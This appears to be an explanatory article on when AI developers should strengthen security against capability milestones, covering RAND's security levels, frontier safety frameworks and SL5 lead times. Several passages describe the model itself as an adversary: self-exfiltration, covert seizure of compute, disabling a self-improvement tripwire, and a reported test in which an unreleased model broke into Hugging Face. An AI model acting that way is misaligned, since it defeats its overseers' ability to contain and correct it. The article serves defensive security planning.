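# Timing AI security against capability milestones

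## Why the order and timing of AI capabilities matter for security

Developers of the most capable AI systems have to decide when to strengthen their security as those systems gain dangerous abilities. A version or two after a model that writes ordinary software, a developer may have one that can find unknown flaws in other people's software, give real help with a biological weapon, or do research that produces a better model. Each new ability changes who would want to steal the model and what they could do with it. Security measures take months or years to put in place, and nobody knows when the abilities will arrive. A developer may therefore start too late and leave a dangerous model poorly protected, or start too early and spend money and slow its research for protection it does not yet need.

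The first of these mistakes is much harder to repair, because nobody can recall a copied file and better security afterwards protects only later models. In its study of how to protect AI models from theft, the American research organisation RAND (2024) counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

### What a developer has to protect, and from whom

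RAND concentrated on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because they combine everything that is expensive about training: the data, the algorithms and the computing, for which it cited reported costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids those costs but still needs the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing to run the model, which RAND put in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring. One advantage for the defender is that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, so a developer can watch for a transfer of that size or block it.

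Research secrets are harder to guard than model weights. In the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They cite an estimate that such insights halved the computing needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival who stole a year's worth could reach the same performance with roughly a third of the computing. The insights are found in code, chat messages and researchers' memories, and some can be explained in a short conversation. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario AI 2027, Dean (2025) compares stealing 1 kilobyte of secrets a month with stealing 2 terabytes of weights. Dean describes the difference as a factor of around a million, but those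 figures give a factor of two billion.

Test environments are closed-off computers on which a developer lets a model attempt dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a practice network, to find out what it can do. The developer has to guard against both intruders and the model itself, which may act on systems outside the test. Both risks also apply to research systems on which models write and run code with little supervision.

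A model can be worth stealing for months before the public hears of it, so its weights need protection before launch. RAND's list of settings in which weights need protection includes training, research and the developer's internal use, as well as public access and installation at a customer's site.

Outside thieves range from hobbyists to national intelligence services. Insiders already have some of the access that an outsider would have to gain, and RAND's experts generally agreed that they are a significant source of risk, though they disagreed about much else. Dean supposes that about 1,000 people at the leading American company had broad access to its secrets in 2024 and that roughly 0.5% of them, or about five people, were leaking to a foreign power. Dean compares this assumed rate with the share of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project.

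The least familiar adversary is the model itself. Dean defines self-exfiltration as a model copying itself to storage outside the buildings where its overseers meant it to stay. In what Dean calls partial subversion, a model gains control of enough computing power to run unmonitored work, and the staff either do not know or cannot regain control without shutting the machines down. Such a model resembles an insider because it has legitimate access behind the defences, but its skill grows with each version the developer trains. Progress in capability therefore makes the model a stronger adversary as well as a more valuable target for thieves.

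### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five levels of protection for model weights, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker each should stop. The table below also lists the resources of each class of attacker, as Dean summarises them, and a few of the measures RAND introduces at each level.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | Some of the added measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
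| SL1 | Amateurs, including untargeted mass attacks | Up to $1,000; several days | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Up to $10,000; several weeks | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million; several months; about 10 professionals | Software interfaces that make copying weights difficult, an insider-threat programme |
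| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million; a year; about 100 people | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion; several years; about 1,000 people | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers |

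The levels are cumulative, so an SL4 system also has all the controls of SL1 to SL3. The scale covers insiders only from SL3 up, and RAND warns that they are among the biggest risks for a developer that has stopped at SL2. RAND describes SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" thwart their attackers, but says only that someone could plausibly claim this of an SL5 system. In 2024 it judged SL5 not yet possible.

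The labels are harder to trust at the higher levels. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A developer that announces SL4 is therefore making a checkable claim about its own controls and a disputable claim about what an attacker can do.

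The scale also covers only part of what a developer has to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built a parallel scale for research secrets, and note that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its secrets at level 2. Neither scale covers attacks by the model itself. Some measures, such as limits on outgoing data, should hinder both a human thief and a model that tries to copy itself, but a high SL rating does not show that a developer can contain its own model.

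### Thresholds, crossings, triggers and lead times

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published document that ties its safeguards to what its models can do. Most of these frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, defined in advance, at which the developer says it needs stronger safeguards. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers could instead use the amount of training compute, which is easy to measure, but a model's size doesn't reliably show how dangerous it is. An explicit limit on risk, such as a maximum yearly probability of mass casualties, would come closest to what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate such figures reliably for AI. The Forum presents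 capability thresholds as the workable compromise.

The crossing is the moment a model gains the ability a threshold describes, whether or not anyone has noticed. The trigger is the evidence that obliges the developer to act under its own rules. Much time can pass between the two. If the tests fail to bring out the model's full ability, or staff run them only every few months, the trigger comes after the crossing. A developer can also make the trigger come first by acting on a test result well short of the ability it fears. This deliberate gap is a safety margin. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how developers should determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

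Lead time is the time between deciding to adopt a security measure and having it working. It is one of the main reasons to define thresholds in advance. The Forum points out that the severe risks in these frameworks, including biological and cyber risks, may take significant resources and lead time to address before a model's release.

### Self-rewriting and the origin of the idea

Self-improvement bears on timing more directly than any other ability, because a system that can improve itself might bring forward every other capability threshold. "Self-rewriting" has at least three senses. A system may change the program around the model, meaning the instructions, tools and control code that steer it, without changing the model's weights. It may change its own weights, for instance by setting up and running further training on itself. Or it may do the research that produces a successor, a new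 model with its own weights. Recursive self-improvement is the loop in which AI helps to build a better AI, which then helps to build the next.

These call for different protection. Controlling edits to the surrounding program means limiting what code the model may alter and run. Controlling changes to the weights means limiting who, or what, may write to them; RAND's study covers copying the weights but not this kind of tampering. A system that does research needs access to research secrets and large amounts of computing, so a developer has to protect both from the system as well as from spies.

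The worry is older than any of these systems. Muehlhauser (2012), in a timeline of early thinking about AI risk, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would not take long to outstrip human powers. The British mathematician I. J. Good described how this could happen. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, and argued that it could design better machines because designing machines is one of those activities. He concluded, in a passage that Scientific American's *Will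 Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reprints, that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and it sets no timetable for safeguards. Still, his proviso implies an order of work. If ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones, as Good expected, the people who build the first have the last clear opportunity to settle how to control it.

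In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) advised commercial projects that might one day surpass human intelligence to build each structural safeguard one step before the stage at which it becomes necessary. For example, by the time an AI can resist changes to its goals, it must already treat those goals as possibly mistaken and its programmers' corrections as evidence about them. He wanted his own nonprofit institute to stay two or more steps ahead. These safeguards were features of the AI's own goals, unlike locks on a server, so they relate to security by analogy.

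Yudkowsky's reason was that the point at which runaway self-improvement becomes possible depends on how much computing power the system has and how good it is at rewriting its own source code, not on how far the safeguards have come. He added that a long development period could make matters worse, because computers improve in the meantime and a less intelligent system could then reach that point.

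Yudkowsky also described an "improvements counter", which is in effect an early trigger. If a system that normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself a day makes 50,000 within 24 hours, the counter alerts the programmers and halts the system. A gentler version stops only the self-improvement at 50,000 and shuts everything down at 51,000. The program checks the count after every improvement, because a fast machine could change a great deal in an hour. Yudkowsky called this a makeshift. It would miss a system that made only a few very large improvements, and a mature system might notice the switch and remove it. He also pictured an AI as source code that edits itself, which is a poor description of models that consist mostly of weights. The point about separate schedules does not depend on that picture, and it also applies to ordinary security, because a model can acquire a dangerous ability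 while the work on the data centre is half done.

### The timing rule

A developer can calculate the latest start date for a security measure by subtracting the measure's lead time from the early-case date for crossing the threshold. The developer sees only a small chance, say 10%, that a model will cross the threshold before that early-case date.

Let s be the month in which work starts and L the lead time in months, so the measure works from month s + L. Let F(t) be the developer's probability that the crossing comes before month t. The measure is late if the crossing comes first, which has probability F(s + L). To keep this probability at or below p, the developer finds the month t for which F(t) = p and starts work no later than month t − L.

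Suppose a developer's median estimate is that AI will reach a capability milestone in 24 months, and the developer sees a 10% chance of this happening before month 12. One of its planned security measures takes 9 months to implement. To keep the risk of finishing late at 10%, the developer must start by month 3 (12 − 9). If it plans around the median instead, it can start a year later, in month 15 (24 − 9), but it then accepts a 50% chance that the measure will not be ready in time.

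A second measure takes 30 months to put in place. Work on it should have started 18 months ago under the cautious plan, or 6 months ago under the median plan. Even if the developer starts now, the measure won't work until month 30. The model would be exposed for 6 months if it crosses the threshold in month 24, and for 18 months if it crosses in month 12.

The 10% limit is a judgement that depends on what the developer saves by waiting and how much harm an exposed model could do. The irreversibility of theft is a reason to keep it low. Lead times are also uncertain. If the 9-month project takes 12 months, a start in month 3 finishes in month 15, and the risk is above 10%. A careful planner would therefore assume an early crossing and a long lead time. The rule also applies to each security measure separately, since a developer reaches a security level only when the slowest measure is in place.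 RAND similarly advises that an organisation that must climb several levels within a few years may have to begin the slow measures of the higher levels while it is still completing the lower ones.

Waiting for a trigger does not solve the problem. If the trigger comes only when a model crosses the capability threshold, the measure that takes 9 months to put in place will be 9 months late, however good the forecast was. A safety margin solves this only if models take at least 9 months to get from the test result to the feared ability, or at least 30 months for the 30-month measure. Recursive self-improvement would shorten that interval if it speeds up progress.

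There are four main views on what developers should do about this. Some people want developers to commit in advance to stronger security and put it in place when evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold or is about to. Others argue that the strongest protections take so long to build that work on them must begin years before any test could show they are needed. A third group wants developers to delay the crossing by deliberately slowing their capability work until security is ready, an approach called pacing. A fourth group wants developers to improve security steadily, year by year, without tying it to milestones that nobody can date.

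## The view that crossing a threshold should trigger stronger security

Under an if-then rule for AI security, if a model reaches a stated level of ability, its developer must have stated protections in place or hold the model back. Most published frontier safety frameworks work this way. METR, a research organisation that introduced the concept of such policies in 2023, compares twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Of the twelve companies, nine set capability thresholds, eleven describe how they will secure model weights, and eight name conditions for halting development.

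Regulators have also adopted this idea. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached.

### The case for committing in advance

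Strong security costs money and slows research. In August 2026 OpenAI gave the cost of one measure, a monitor that samples a model's internal activity at every token and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. The monitor adds roughly 20% to the computing bill, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). For reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), OpenAI requires it only on models at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models. Running it on every model the company ever trained would have used a great deal of computing to watch systems too weak to do much harm.

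A developer can also follow an if-then rule without knowing when its models will cross the threshold, because it tests them and acts on the results. In a report on how its members build their frameworks, the Frontier Model Forum argues that this structure avoids both investing in safeguards too early and delaying once a model's abilities approach a critical level.

Supporters are probably most persuaded by the argument that thresholds commit a company in advance. When a model is finished and a launch date is near, many people in the company have reasons to find a worrying test result unconvincing. A rule written a year earlier is harder to argue away. The Frontier Model Forum warns that without thresholds set in advance, decisions about safety measures may become ad hoc. It adds that thresholds create accountability, speed up decisions inside the company, and give any outside overseer a concrete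 standard to apply.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic counts the pressure that the policy put on its own staff among the policy's past successes. It says safety work is hard to prioritise without that pressure, because the work needs several teams and can conflict with commercial aims. This is the company's assessment of its own policy, and an outsider can't tell how much of its security Anthropic would have built without the policy.

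Lead time is the weak point of if-then rules, so their supporters need a way to start work before a threshold is crossed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to starting work on safeguards when a system appears likely to cross a threshold, before it has made a formal finding. That helps with measures that take weeks or a few months, but much less with those that take years, unless "likely to cross" means likely to cross years from now.

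### From threat model to missing safeguard

A framework begins with a threat model, an account of who could use an AI system to cause what harm, and by what steps. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways to build one. Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as the release of a biological weapon, and ask how AI might enable it, or they can start from a model's capabilities and ask how someone might misuse them. They then use expert surveys, workshops and tabletop exercises to identify the tasks on which the model would make a difference.

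OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which dangers deserve a threshold. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible causal path to the harm. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021. It must also strike at once or be impossible to remedy. OpenAI wants the rule in place beforehand because it could not respond to such a harm after the fact.

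The threshold is the level of ability at which a model can meaningfully help cause harm. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and, as METR quotes it, defines each as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause a given harm. OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area: a model with High ability significantly increases an existing risk, while one with Critical ability creates a new kind of threat.

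OpenAI then runs automated evaluations, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached the threshold. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available tools, to approximate what a capable attacker could get out of it. It can also commission more detailed "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to make the model do harm. OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because better techniques may later draw out more.

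The results go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The committee can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more research. It considers the scores alongside all its other evidence, so a high score alone doesn't determine its finding. The committee only makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. They can decide without the committee, although the board may reverse their decision.

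If the finding is High, OpenAI requires many security controls, including overlapping layers of defence, access limited to people whose jobs require it, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock incident staff and independent audits. Unlike RAND, OpenAI does not tie its standard to a class of attacker. It refers only to "external and internal adversaries", so readers of the framework cannot tell whether a High model gets roughly SL3 or SL4 protection.

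Anthropic has been more explicit about how a threat model determines the level of security. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard has to stop. (ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3, is its current package of protections.) Anthropic reasoned that its biological threat model involves large numbers of people getting access to a model without safeguards, and that a general method for bypassing the model's refusals is more likely to cause this than theft. The few employees who could steal the weights therefore added little to the risk. This reasoning is sensible for that threat, but it would not apply to a model that is also very good at breaking into computer networks, because a single government could do great harm with one stolen copy.

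The last step applies when the required protection is missing. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until the safeguards are sufficient. At Critical, it will halt further development until it has specified the safeguards and security a Critical model needs, which it had not done when it published the framework. OpenAI may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must rigorously confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

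Such clauses are common. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Google may make adopting its protocols depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. The Forum describes the dilemma behind these clauses. A developer that holds to a fixed standard may fall behind less careful rivals. But if every developer considers only the risk its own model adds to existing risk, many small increases can add up to a large one without any model crossing a threshold.

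Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to delay development if it has a clear lead with a model that has crossed its automated-research threshold, or if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race with a careless rival, though it may still choose to.

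### The thresholds in December 2026

OpenAI's thresholds date from 15 April 2025. On 18 August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, which it thought no longer fitted the systems it was building. It appears not to have published the revision by early December. On 28 September it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for training runs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties and does not replace the April 2025 framework.

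In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. Its *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, rates the Astra model Critical for cyber ability, so Astra seems to have reached that level before the delayed update.

The table gives thresholds from three companies. OpenAI's are from 2025, and Anthropic's are from version 3.4 of its policy, effective from 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's are from version 3.0 of its framework as it stood in December 2025, when METR compared it with the other companies' policies.

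| Developer | Area | Threshold | Security attached to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Cyber, High | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI | Cyber, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a broad goal | Halt development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |
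| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, High | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human help | Halt, as above |
| OpenAI | Self-improvement, High | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | OpenAI's High standard |
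| OpenAI | Self-improvement, Critical | Is a superhuman research agent, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | Halt, as above |
| Anthropic | Cyber | No threshold | None |
| Anthropic | Known biological and chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them | Own plan: ASL-3. For the industry: precautions against opportunistic theft |
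| Anthropic | Novel biological and chemical weapons | Substitutes for the scarce specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need | Own plan: at least ASL-3. For the industry: roughly SL4 |
| Anthropic | AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI-driven automation doubles the pace of progress | Own plan: ambitious security research, and logging of all critical development work. For the industry: roughly SL4 |
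| Google DeepMind | Cyber | Critical capability level for misuse | Recommended level, adjustable to what other developers do |
| Google DeepMind | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | As above |
| Google DeepMind | AI research | Critical capability levels for machine-learning research | As above |

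The companies differ most over cyber ability. OpenAI treats it as a reason to halt development, while under Anthropic's policy a large improvement in a model's ability to break into computers does not by itself trigger any security requirement. SL4 appears only in Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own. Its own plan for automated research commits it to studying how to withstand the world's best-resourced attackers, but not to reaching a particular security level by the time a model crosses the threshold.

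### The order of milestones, and the stage at which security rises

OpenAI assumes that models will reach High before Critical within each capability area, but it assumes no order between areas. It says that a model that reaches Critical in self-improvement will require large investments in security, operations and safety research, and that OpenAI must have made significant progress on them by the time a model reaches High. The plan relies on a long gap between a model that assists researchers and one that replaces them. If the assistants speed up the research, OpenAI will have less time than it planned for.

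All three of OpenAI's High thresholds require the same security standard, and the first one a model crosses protects its weights from theft for any purpose, so the order matters little for weight security. For a model with High cyber ability, OpenAI also requires safeguards against the model itself before large-scale internal use. A model that can break out of its test environment or evade monitoring would undermine OpenAI's ability to control all the other risks. This suggests testing for cyber ability first, although OpenAI sets no such priority.

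Anthropic gives automated AI research a similar role. It warns that once AI speeds up AI research, all the other threats on its list could develop very quickly. Its recommendations are therefore strictest for that threshold, and cover both attackers backed by leading states and malicious insiders, including the company's chief executive.

Anthropic's experience suggests that models' abilities do not develop in neat steps. Its first policy, from 2023, treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later Anthropic made that ability a checkpoint for further testing instead, because it had decided that the ability, at the level it had described, did not call for ASL-3. In March 2025 it also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below, because thresholds "do not naturally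 come grouped in discrete levels".

When OpenAI's protections apply depends on their type and the model's capability level. For a High model, security controls apply during development, and safeguards against misuse apply before external release. For a Critical model, both apply during development. OpenAI extends this requirement to models it forecasts will reach Critical, which is the closest the framework comes to requiring security before training.

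The tests do not quite match this schedule. OpenAI runs its standard evaluations before deployment, and adds a checkpoint during development only if its forecasts suggest that the model could cause severe harm before release. A model could therefore have High capability, which formally requires High security, for weeks or months of training before anyone makes the finding that puts that requirement into effect.

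Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The 2026 version has no equivalent rule for each stage. Instead, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it assesses its models and protections together.

### Whether the thresholds are too loose to trigger anything

OpenAI's biological threshold depends on what counts as "meaningful" help, and its cyber threshold depends on which targets count as "reasonably hardened". Two honest people could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model had crossed either threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the 2025 version, expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially for cyber. Its larger complaint is that OpenAI generally does not state how sure it must be that its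 safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

More exact wording is possible, but it can delay confirmation that a threshold has been crossed. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement requires a generational improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to its o3 model, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of that pace. Three months at that pace would produce about three new generations before the company could confirm the crossing by this measure. The other test, a superhuman research agent, could give earlier warning, but OpenAI attaches no number to it.

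Anthropic has had similar trouble. Under its policy, progress has doubled if one year brings as much as two years would have brought before. In its example, if computing and efficiency each used to improve threefold a year, the overall gain was ninefold, and a doubled pace would bring a gain of about 81-fold. The baseline is the fastest sustained progress Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to the research. In July 2026, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed constant. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

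Supporters can reply that fixed tests go out of date. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, as METR notes, but most developers do not. Anthropic gave up prespecified tests in 2024, arguing that they might miss new risks or give warnings too early. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since proposed a common standard for the industry. It would base capability limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories would struggle to compare their scores and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

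The claim that loose thresholds trigger nothing is also false in at least one case. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, under a threshold with no number in it. A better objection is that loose wording lets the developer choose when the trigger occurs. Loose wording also affects the "then" half of the rule, which gets less attention. Even if OpenAI declares a crossing promptly, the declaration is of limited use if the framework does not say what security must follow.

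Anthropic's preferred remedy is for outside bodies to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough. It is starting with external reviews of its Risk Reports. It calls these reviews an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for them.

### Whether internal use escapes the rules

A model can be stolen or do damage before its launch. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Safeguards that take effect at release would not have prevented the break-in. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model because, according to Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

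Defenders of the frameworks can point out that the rules already apply to more than released models. OpenAI's framework covers significant agents that only its own staff use, if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems. Even *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* credits the 2025 version with taking misaligned models in internal use seriously, which the earlier version had barely done. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. Its Risk Reports must also cover any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

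These provisions answer much of the objection, but they don't cover some internal use. Anthropic's 30 days run from its own finding, which may come well after staff have started using the model. OpenAI's rule for High self-improvement is odder, because this danger arises almost entirely inside the company, yet at High the framework specifies only security controls for it. It requires safeguards for large-scale internal use only when a model has High cyber ability.

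OpenAI's practice now goes beyond its framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safety reviews before a model may move from research to internal use and from internal use to release. The company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and it monitors all internal use in which models operate tools. In September it had argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, which would make the check happen earlier, during training.

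OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed a similar rule for the whole industry. According to InfoCom, companies would have to show that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to exceed a set level of capability. The requirement would therefore apply before a model crosses the threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI left open how the rule would be enforced.

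## The view that security must be built years before it is needed

A company that has to show its safeguards just before a model reaches a capability threshold can show only what it has already built. A few months' notice may be enough to set up login rules and monitoring software. But the strongest protection also requires special buildings, chips with unusual security features, carefully vetted staff and trustworthy suppliers, which a developer cannot put in place on short notice after a test comes back positive. People who plan by lead time conclude that work on these slower parts should start now, regardless of current test results.

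The most detailed plan of this kind comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025 and brings together security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. In the first draft of the task force's standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) argue that keeping SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 "requires starting now". The draft is intended mainly for companies close to automating their own AI research. They also cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, so a project that kept to their schedule might still finish a year after the danger arrived.

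### The parts that take years

The draft contains 43 security controls that supplement the US government's general catalogue. Thiergart and colleagues selected the ones that they think a developer must plan years ahead, and left most of SL5's other required controls for later versions. They do not say how long any of the 43 takes to implement or rank them by speed, so a developer cannot work out its latest start date from the draft alone.

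Every machine that can reach a protected model has to sit in a "Red Zone", a room that follows American intelligence agencies' rules for handling secret material. Its walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproofed barrier, and it has no windows unless a safety code requires them. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals from computers, which a skilled spy can use to reconstruct data. Thiergart and colleagues want builders to design this shielding into the structure as far as possible. They also want security to influence the choice of site, which is hard to change once the data centre is built. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 experts, argues more generally that security features in AI data centres are simpler and cheaper to include at the outset, and sometimes cannot be added later. Companies are building data centres at a record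 rate, and each one they finish without these features is another that somebody would later have to rebuild or abandon.

Chips take at least as long. An SL5 accelerator (the specialised processor that trains and runs models) must block its host computer from accessing its memory, encrypt whatever it sends to other accelerators, resist physical tampering and refuse unsigned code. Designers must include these features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory, so a developer that wants them must persuade the manufacturer years before delivery. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor for memory isolation and code checks, and commercial chip makers do not design against physical attacks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that developers also have limited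 bargaining power because few companies make AI-specific hardware.

Staffing takes time because the developer must set up a vetting operation before it can vet anyone. The draft sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and people at the top two levels are also interviewed, as are their referees. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be there at all times. The developer must rescreen top-level staff every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how this would work for foreign staff, or how much monitoring California and Illinois privacy laws would permit.

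Copying the government's system would not help much. In *Security*, a talk to AI security researchers and policymakers, Thiergart (2025) said that US clearances were too slow for the AI industry and that many technical staff were not US citizens. She also thought there was no time to move the supply chain to the United States. The draft instead calls for developers to keep an inventory of suppliers, pass their security requirements down to subcontractors, and inspect important parts for tampering and counterfeits. Meeting these demands is slow mainly because other companies have to agree to them.

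The last slow part is the layout of the network. SL5 systems have no connection to outside networks, and the weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", inner networks that each occupy a single building. Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps how fast data can leave, so that even an undetected thief would need too long to copy the model. For example, if a model's weights take up 4 terabytes and the developer wants theft to take at least a year, the cap must be about 127 kilobytes a second. At four bytes a token, that allows roughly 30,000 tokens of text a second across the whole enclave. The draft lets each developer set the actual cap. Installing the hardware is faster than constructing a new building, but the developer has to reorganise training around the cap, because large transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted disks.

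### Which measures can wait for a trigger

SL3, the level meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, takes far less time. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against 31 attack routes that RAND rates as highly feasible. RAND designed the controls so that a developer can put them in place step by step within 6 to 12 months. The task force's list for SL5, adapted from the same federal catalogue, has 43 controls because it covers only the slow part of SL5, so the larger number for SL3 does not mean that SL3 is harder.

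A developer at SL2 can therefore wait for a trigger before moving to SL3, as long as the trigger occurs up to a year before the crossing. Protections for research secrets divide similarly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that the lower levels largely extend ordinary company controls and need-to-know rules, while the higher levels require increasingly isolated systems and facilities.

Published estimates for SL5 as a whole range from one to three years. The longest is in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay Nevo wrote for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Nevo, who co-authored RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national programme lasting two to three years. The table sorts the main kinds of work by whether a developer can wait for a trigger before starting them.

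| Work | Published estimate of the time | Can it wait for a trigger? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL3 controls | 6 to 12 months (RAND) | Yes, with up to a year's warning |
| Buildings to intelligence-agency standards | Years (Thiergart and colleagues) | No |
| Security features in chips | Years, and fixed before tapeout (Thiergart and colleagues) | No |
| Vetting operation and supplier controls | Years of planning, with no separate figure (Thiergart and colleagues) | No |
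| Switching on SL5 once the slow parts exist | 3 to 6 months, as a target (Institute for Security and Technology) | Yes, with about six months' warning |
| SL3 to SL5 as a top government priority | About 12 months (Dean) | Only with a year's warning and that level of help |
| National programme to make SL5 possible | 2 to 3 years (Nevo) | No |

The 12-month estimate is the most optimistic and has the weakest basis. Dean assumes a top-priority government effort at a time when AI systems are better than any human at cybersecurity. He also draws on a poll in which ten workshop participants gave a 33% chance that the US government would bring security up to SL5 within six months of discovering the theft of a strong model. In an earlier poll of 27 participants, 56% disagreed that SL5 for a whole frontier project would take less than six months, even with a dedicated budget of more than $100 billion.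 Both polls were small and surveyed people who chose to attend AI security workshops, but most participants in the larger one doubted that money could make up for a late start.

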